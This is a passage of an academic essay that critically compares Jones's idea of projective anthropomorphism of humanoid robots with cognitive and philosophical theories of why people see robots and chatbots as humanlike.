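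Jones also described an "illusion of expertise". Roboticists predicted how children would develop as confidently as they described their robots' motors, and few articles quoted psychologists. Javier Movellan, the investigator who had waved RUBI's hand, told *Wired* in 2010 that parents would accept robots when they saw them making their children "stronger, smarter, happier, more sociable and more affective". Jones pointed out that his preschool project collected no data on whether the children learned more or became more sociable. She added that there was no evidence for the opposite view either.

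The study supports Jones's claim that a parent can meet the semiotic robot first. It is weaker evidence about what parents go on to believe, because she analysed the pages and not their readers, and a mother who reads the iPal advertisement might not take it seriously.

### Easier ways to be an other

Other writers require less of a robot before they call it an other. The philosopher Don Ihde describes some technologies as "quasi-others", which are not others in the way that people are but which we experience as more than ordinary objects. AIBO qualifies, since children drew back from it and waited for it to act. Ihde's term describes how a machine appears to someone interacting with it, whereas Jones wants to know whether it gains a place in that person's self. Tom's robot could keep its place in his self while switched off, but a child who treated AIBO as a quasi-other all afternoon might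 never think of it again.

*Persons or Things* considers whether, morally and legally, we may use and even abuse robots as we see fit or should recognise them as "a kind of socially significant other". It argues that robots fit neither classification. The quoted phrase is close to Jones's, but deciding how we ought to treat a robot would not make its voice part of anyone's self, and a lack of legal standing would not prevent its voice from becoming part of one.

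Jones herself sounds more welcoming in her 2018 handbook chapter, where she uses a Ray Bradbury story about a robot grandmother to illustrate how complex relationships with robots could become. She suggests that a social model of selfhood, in which relationships make us who we are, could help people adapt to living with robots. This is compatible with her stricter condition, since a relationship can change someone even if the other party never becomes a distinct voice within them.

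Chatbots make that condition easier to meet in one respect, because they can give replies that nobody in the user's life would give. A chatbot may still fail to meet it if it mostly agrees with the user, since a companion that restates the user's opinions in better prose would be closer to Pygmalion's statue than to Tom's robot.

People form attachments to such programs. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot made by the company Luka, write online about their friendships and romances with it. Their posts are better evidence of affection than of a new voice in the self, because a person can describe a chatbot as a partner without imagining how she looks from its point of view. To apply Jones's condition, a researcher would have to find out what a user imagines the chatbot saying when she isn't using it, and whether anyone else she knows would say the same thing. The forums complicate even this,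 because other users comment on the relationship and give advice, so the voice she imagines may come partly from them.

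## How Jones's account differs from cognitive theories of anthropomorphism

Well before Jones offered her account, psychologists had tried to explain why people see human qualities in machines. The best-known explanation is the three-factor theory, which Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. They define anthropomorphism as attributing human characteristics or mental states to nonhuman things, "real or imagined", and try to predict when people will do it more and when they will do it less.

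One factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when something unfamiliar moves or speaks. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, give the example of a robot that backs away when somebody approaches. One observer may think it is frightened, and another that it is politely making way. Both draw on what they know about people. The other two factors are motives. People want to understand what the thing is doing, and they want company.

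If the wish for company matters, lonely people should anthropomorphise more. Epley and his colleagues tested this in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). They showed people gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so its owner has to get up, and Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that gives hugs. Participants rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The prediction held for chronically lonely people and for people whom the researchers had made to feel lonely. Lonelier people also believed more strongly in religious agents such as God.

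Jennifer Bartz and two colleagues at McGill University repeated the gadget test online with 178 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*. Lonely participants again saw more human traits in the gadgets. Participants who wrote about someone close to them before the ratings anthropomorphised less than those who wrote about an acquaintance. But attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness and with signs of rejection, predicted the ratings better than loneliness did. The wish for contact seems to matter, but it may come more from fear of losing people than from being without them.

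In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) doubt that such ratings measure belief. They argue that people asked how much free will a pillow has must treat "free will" as a metaphor, and would answer no if asked whether the pillow literally had any. They are probably right about the literal answer, but metaphor alone does not explain why lonely people give higher ratings.

### A fast impression and a slower judgement

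In *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues propose that people first classify a thing as humanlike, quickly and without effort, and may then correct that impression by thinking about it. Forty students in Japan played a version of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and arms. The students read out the clues to the robot, which a hidden assistant controlled so that it always got three right and two wrong. The robot reacted emotionally with some students, for example by raising its hands and exclaiming "Yippee", and stayed neutral with the others. Afterwards the researchers told half the students that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers, to make them reflect, and told the rest that their answers would be anonymous.

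The questionnaires measured how human the robot seemed. The researchers measured faster impressions with a timed task in which students glimpsed a picture of a robot, then had half a second to classify a silhouette as human or object. The robot also asked each student to rate its performance out of 100, because earlier research had found that people rate a computer more generously when that computer asks for the rating.

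Students rated the emotional robot higher on human traits (3.7 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and gave it better marks (about 73 against 64), although it had played identically. But the results supported neither of the researchers' two hypotheses. Expecting to explain their answers did not significantly change what students wrote, and the timed task was unrelated to how they treated the robot.

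The researchers then built their model on a different pattern in the data. Among students who expected anonymity, those who saw more human traits in the robot also gave it better marks, but there was no such link among those who expected to explain themselves. Złotowski and colleagues reasoned that the anonymous students had simply reported their quick impression, while the others had corrected the impression they reported but still let the original one influence their marks. This explanation is plausible, but they analysed the two groups of twenty separately. A link that is statistically significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ, so the model still needs an experiment to test it.

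Jones thinks the two-process idea has "intuitive appeal", though she describes the evidence as tentative. It would explain why people respond socially to machines even when they know what they are dealing with. In the 1960s, researchers talked at length to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, although they worked in the laboratory that had produced it and knew how simple it was. Jones offers Turkle's encounter with the robot Cog as a similar case. When Turkle visited Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, Cog made eye contact and followed her movements. She called her response involuntary and "visceral", and had to fight it even though she knew that Cog was a machine.

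### What the theories leave out

Jones has three complaints about these theories. They explain reactions to an object that someone can see or hear at the time, usually during a short experiment, "as if in a vacuum". They omit what the encounter means in that person's life. Turkle, for example, made her reaction in the laboratory part of her own story and had reasons for telling it in a book. The theories also do not explain why people build humanoid robots, or why many cultures have told stories about them for thousands of years.

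The complaint about present objects is overstated. Epley and his colleagues included imagined agents in their definition and tested belief in God. Złotowski and colleagues also note that people attribute minds to robots they have seen only in pictures.

Jones is right that neither theory explains what Cog meant to Turkle, but they were only meant to explain why people anthropomorphize. Still, this approach loses detail about individual relationships. Each of Bartz's participants listed six traits of a particular person and imagined being with them, but the comparison only required knowing whether that person was a loved one or an acquaintance. A psychologist following Hermans would want to know who the person was and what their voice says within the participant. Jones does not pursue these questions, although her earlier work laid the groundwork for them.

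Jones's best objection to cognitive theories is that they don't explain why people imagine and build humanoids at all, which is the question she concentrates on. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, report one evolutionary proposal that early humans who readily saw faces and bodies in ambiguous shapes were quicker to recognise predators and to tell friends from enemies. This might explain why people see faces in rocks, but it doesn't explain why they would carve faces themselves.

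The motives in the three-factor theory might also explain why people build humanoid robots. A lonely person could want to build a companion, and someone puzzled by the mind could want to build a model of it. Brooks and his colleagues gave the second reason for making humanoids like Cog, along with the practical aim of a flexible, general-purpose robot. Jones could reply that this explains one laboratory's decision but not the much older image that made a humanoid seem worth building. Even so, her objections show only that the cognitive theories are limited, not that any of their findings are wrong.

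### Reacting, designing and expecting

Jones places the forms of anthropomorphism that roboticists usually study on a single dimension, from reactive anthropomorphism (involuntary responses like Turkle's) to proactive anthropomorphism (the deliberate design of humanlike features). Kaspar, a doll-like robot from the University of Hertfordshire, has a simplified boy's face and plays peekaboo with autistic children to help them develop social skills. Leka, a small sphere made for similar work, flashes happy expressions when a child gets a task right.

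Projective anthropomorphism is "an unconscious bias towards anticipating humanlike characteristics in robots". Jones places it on a second dimension that crosses the first, so it could accompany a reaction or a design without being identical to either. She sees signs of this bias in how people write about and illustrate robots. A human shape is impractical for many workplace robots, but articles about automation often carry pictures of humanoids anyway. The headlines changed from warnings in 2017 that robots would take people's jobs to promises in 2018 that robots would create new ones, but the pictures still showed humanoids. Jones accepts that journalists choose these pictures deliberately because readers respond to them, but she wants to know why readers respond.

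Jones puts reacting and designing at opposite ends of a single dimension, which does not work well. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "anthropomorphism" for the human qualities that users perceive and "anthropomimesis" for the humanlike features that developers design in. The field needs a distinction like this, since a review they cite found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in 57 studies, and most often no definition at all. In their scheme, a robot can score high on both. Kaspar has a humanlike face by design and may also provoke a strong reaction, so it would have to sit at both ends of Jones's scale at once.

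Axelsson and Shevlin want the distinction partly in order to decide who is responsible when a humanlike robot does harm. They would hold designers responsible for aggressive use of humanlike features, and users more responsible for impressions peculiar to them, with exceptions for vulnerable people such as children. Projective anthropomorphism is hard to fit into this division. A child who has never met a robot may draw one with a face, though no developer has designed one for her to perceive. Nobody in particular is responsible for the image of robots she relies on. If Jones's bias exists, it could influence the developer as well as the user, which is a good reason to keep it separate from both.

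### Drawing a human

Psychologists use the word "projection" in several incompatible ways. Freud meant a defence in which people see their own unwelcome traits in others to avoid noticing them in themselves. Social psychologists also use it for a simpler bias, the assumption that other people are like oneself, and Jones cites Roy Baumeister and colleagues as holding that the evidence favours this version over Freud's. Jung thought projection could be useful because people discover a hidden part of their personality by first seeing it in somebody else and then recognising it as their own.

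In each of these cases, I can be wrong about a real person, whereas a projective test involves no other person to be wrong about. In the Rorschach test, someone describes what they see in a series of inkblots, and in the Thematic Apperception Test, they tell stories about ambiguous pictures. The psychologist treats the answers as signs of that person's private way of organising experience. Jones uses this sense of projection but not the tests.

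Jones's closest comparison is the House-Tree-Person test, in which someone draws a house, a tree and a person freehand. She writes that it is as if our species had been told to draw "Human" and had come up with humanlike automata. The stories people tell about these automata would then reveal how people experience being human.

Turkle had already compared robots to Rorschach inkblots, on which people project their own concerns. Jones rejects the comparison because an inkblot is neutral, whereas a robot has a definite appearance and a programmed manner. A robot also responds to people. Paro, a robot seal, makes eye contact and reacts differently to gentle and aggressive stroking. People also bring their culture's expectations to a robot before it has done anything. Finally, Turkle describes what people project onto a robot in front of them, while Jones asks why human beings make robots.

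The drawing test is an imperfect comparison. A psychologist can learn something from one person's drawing because other people have drawn different things after the same instructions, but there is only one humanity, and it received no instructions. People have also built vast numbers of machines that look nothing like themselves, and Jones would have to account for these before treating the humanoid as especially revealing. She mentions one difficult case herself, the software "robots" that websites try to screen out by having users confirm they are human.

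### A dialogue with the mirror

Jones calls projective anthropomorphism "a dialogue with ourselves", but in this paper she draws on Jung and the psychoanalysts rather than Bakhtin or Hermans. She takes from Jung the idea of a symbol as the best available expression of something not yet clearly conscious, and speculates that the humanoid robot expresses our experience of being separate, autonomous agents. Erich Fromm defined man as the animal that can say "I". Otto Rank thought that stories about doubles might express a desire for immortality, and Jones suggests that stories about humanoid machines may do the same.

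Jones takes the idea of the mirror from Jacques Lacan, who argued that a young child, fascinated by its reflection, forms its first idea of an "I" from an image outside itself, so the self depends on an Other from the start. At around eighteen months, most children who see a smudge on their face in a mirror will touch their own face. Elephants, dolphins and magpies also pass versions of this test, but Jones observes that only human beings make objects in their own image. People were carving human figures from mammoth ivory at least 35,000 years ago. She admits that nobody can know what these figures meant to their makers, and that they probably meant something different from what robots mean now. This weakens her case, because a very old habit is evidence of a lasting need only if it has remained the same habit.

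Jones writes that it is as if we try to build a human because we want to understand how one works. Some roboticists do this deliberately, in an approach that Damiano and Dumouchel call "synthetic anthropology." They build humanlike robots and learn about people by comparing them with the robots. Unlike a reflection, such a robot can behave in a way that proves its builder's theory wrong.

The mirror is a strange model of dialogue for Jones to use, because she had objected that Pygmalion's statue has no voice and only embodies what its maker wanted. The same objection applies to a humanoid that merely reflects humanity. Her title makes more sense if the dialogue is between the people who tell the stories. Asimov, for instance, wrote his kindly machines in answer to Čapek's rebels, and a reader can side with either writer. Jones does not develop this possibility, which would have connected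 projective anthropomorphism to the rest of her work.

Jones offers no measure of projective anthropomorphism and no prediction that could fail. She argues that the concept is worthwhile because it lets researchers ask questions that cognitive models exclude, and says its usefulness remains to be explored. This is a fair defence of a first paper, but it won't be enough in the long run, since a mistaken concept can also lead to new questions. Researchers could ask people to draw a robot for a job in which a human body would be useless, and count how many give it a face. A high count would not show an unconscious need, because people might have learned from films what a robot looks like. Comparing people who grew up with different stories would help, but Jones leaves cultural differences to later work.

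### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain people's behaviour towards robots without assuming an unconscious need. People can see Michelangelo's *David* as a piece of marble, as a statue, or as the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath. In the same way, they argue, a social robot is machinery, a figure made from it, and a character people imagine. Someone who greets the robot is joining in a pretence with the character and still knows that it is a machine. This resembles Jones's view of RUBI's pizza game as make-believe, but Clark and Fischer extend the idea to robots that do jobs.

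One conversation they analyse involves Smooth, a wheeled robot that brought water to three Danish adults and spoke to them in English. When it said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although Smooth had no arms and could not drink. Moments later, still smiling at the robot, she tilted her head towards her companions and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a human guest who spoke English. Fischer had shown in 2021 that people can treat a robot as a character at one moment and as a machine the next. Analysing an exchange turn by turn shows these shifts, whereas a questionnaire at the end would reduce Beth's behaviour to a score.

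Beth does not seem to have made a quick mistake and corrected it on reflection. She ignored the missing arms from the start and was still smiling at the robot after she had stopped talking to it. Her choice of language also shows whom she was addressing, which matters for Bakhtin's idea of the utterance. Fischer's method would therefore have suited Jones, who had no comparable way of observing when people start and stop including a robot in a conversation. It would not reveal whether the robot had a point of view.

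The distinction between character and machine may also explain some odd answers in another study that Clark and Fischer discuss. After ninety children and teenagers spent fifteen minutes with the humanoid robot Robovie, 60% said it had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. On the depiction view, the question about feelings applies to the character and the question about selling applies to the machine, and "Robovie" names both.

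Byron Reeves, who studies how people respond to media, thinks all this sounds too deliberate. In Stanford News' *New model seeks to explain how humans interact socially with robots*, he points out that people may jump at a dinosaur on a cinema screen before reminding themselves that it isn't real. Clark and Fischer answer that understanding a depiction is also fast, and that readers of a novel don't have to immerse themselves again with each sentence. Malle and Zhao (2023) object that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and at other times that people think of them as depictions. Only the second claim is about psychology, and Beth's toast supports it better than it supports the first.

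Jones's account differs from the depiction view most clearly over the makers' intentions. Clark and Fischer hold that people interpret a robot by working out what its makers meant it to represent, as they do with *David*, whereas Jones looks for meanings that no maker intended. Clark and Fischer also regard depicting as a basic way of communicating, which children begin to use at about eighteen months. This suggests a simpler explanation of the ivory figures, which is that people depict what they want to communicate about, including one another. The cave paintings that Clark and Fischer mention show horses and bulls as well as hunters, so people were not looking only for their own reflection.

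### Whose image it is

Coeckelbergh (2021), a philosopher of technology, comes closer to Jones in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*. He rejects both the view that robots are mere tools which users mistake for people and the view that we should welcome them as others. He argues that robots can never be wholly other because people make them, name them and fit them into stories. A family that gives its household robot a woman's name, for example, draws on and helps to sustain the expectation that women do the housework. Like Jones, he thinks that a robot's meaning goes beyond the machine and that designers cannot fully control this meaning, since a user may suddenly take a friendly gesture as hostile.

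Coeckelbergh finds this meaning in shared language and practices, so he does not need an unconscious. He also asks who benefits, and warns that talk of robots as others can distract from how a company can use a friendly robot to collect data or influence what people buy. Jones's talk of what "our species" does can similarly distract from the particular firms that decide to build humanoids and pay to advertise them. An unconscious bias might help explain why the advertisements in her study of children's robots appeal to parents, but the companies chose the words and changed them when they became a liability.
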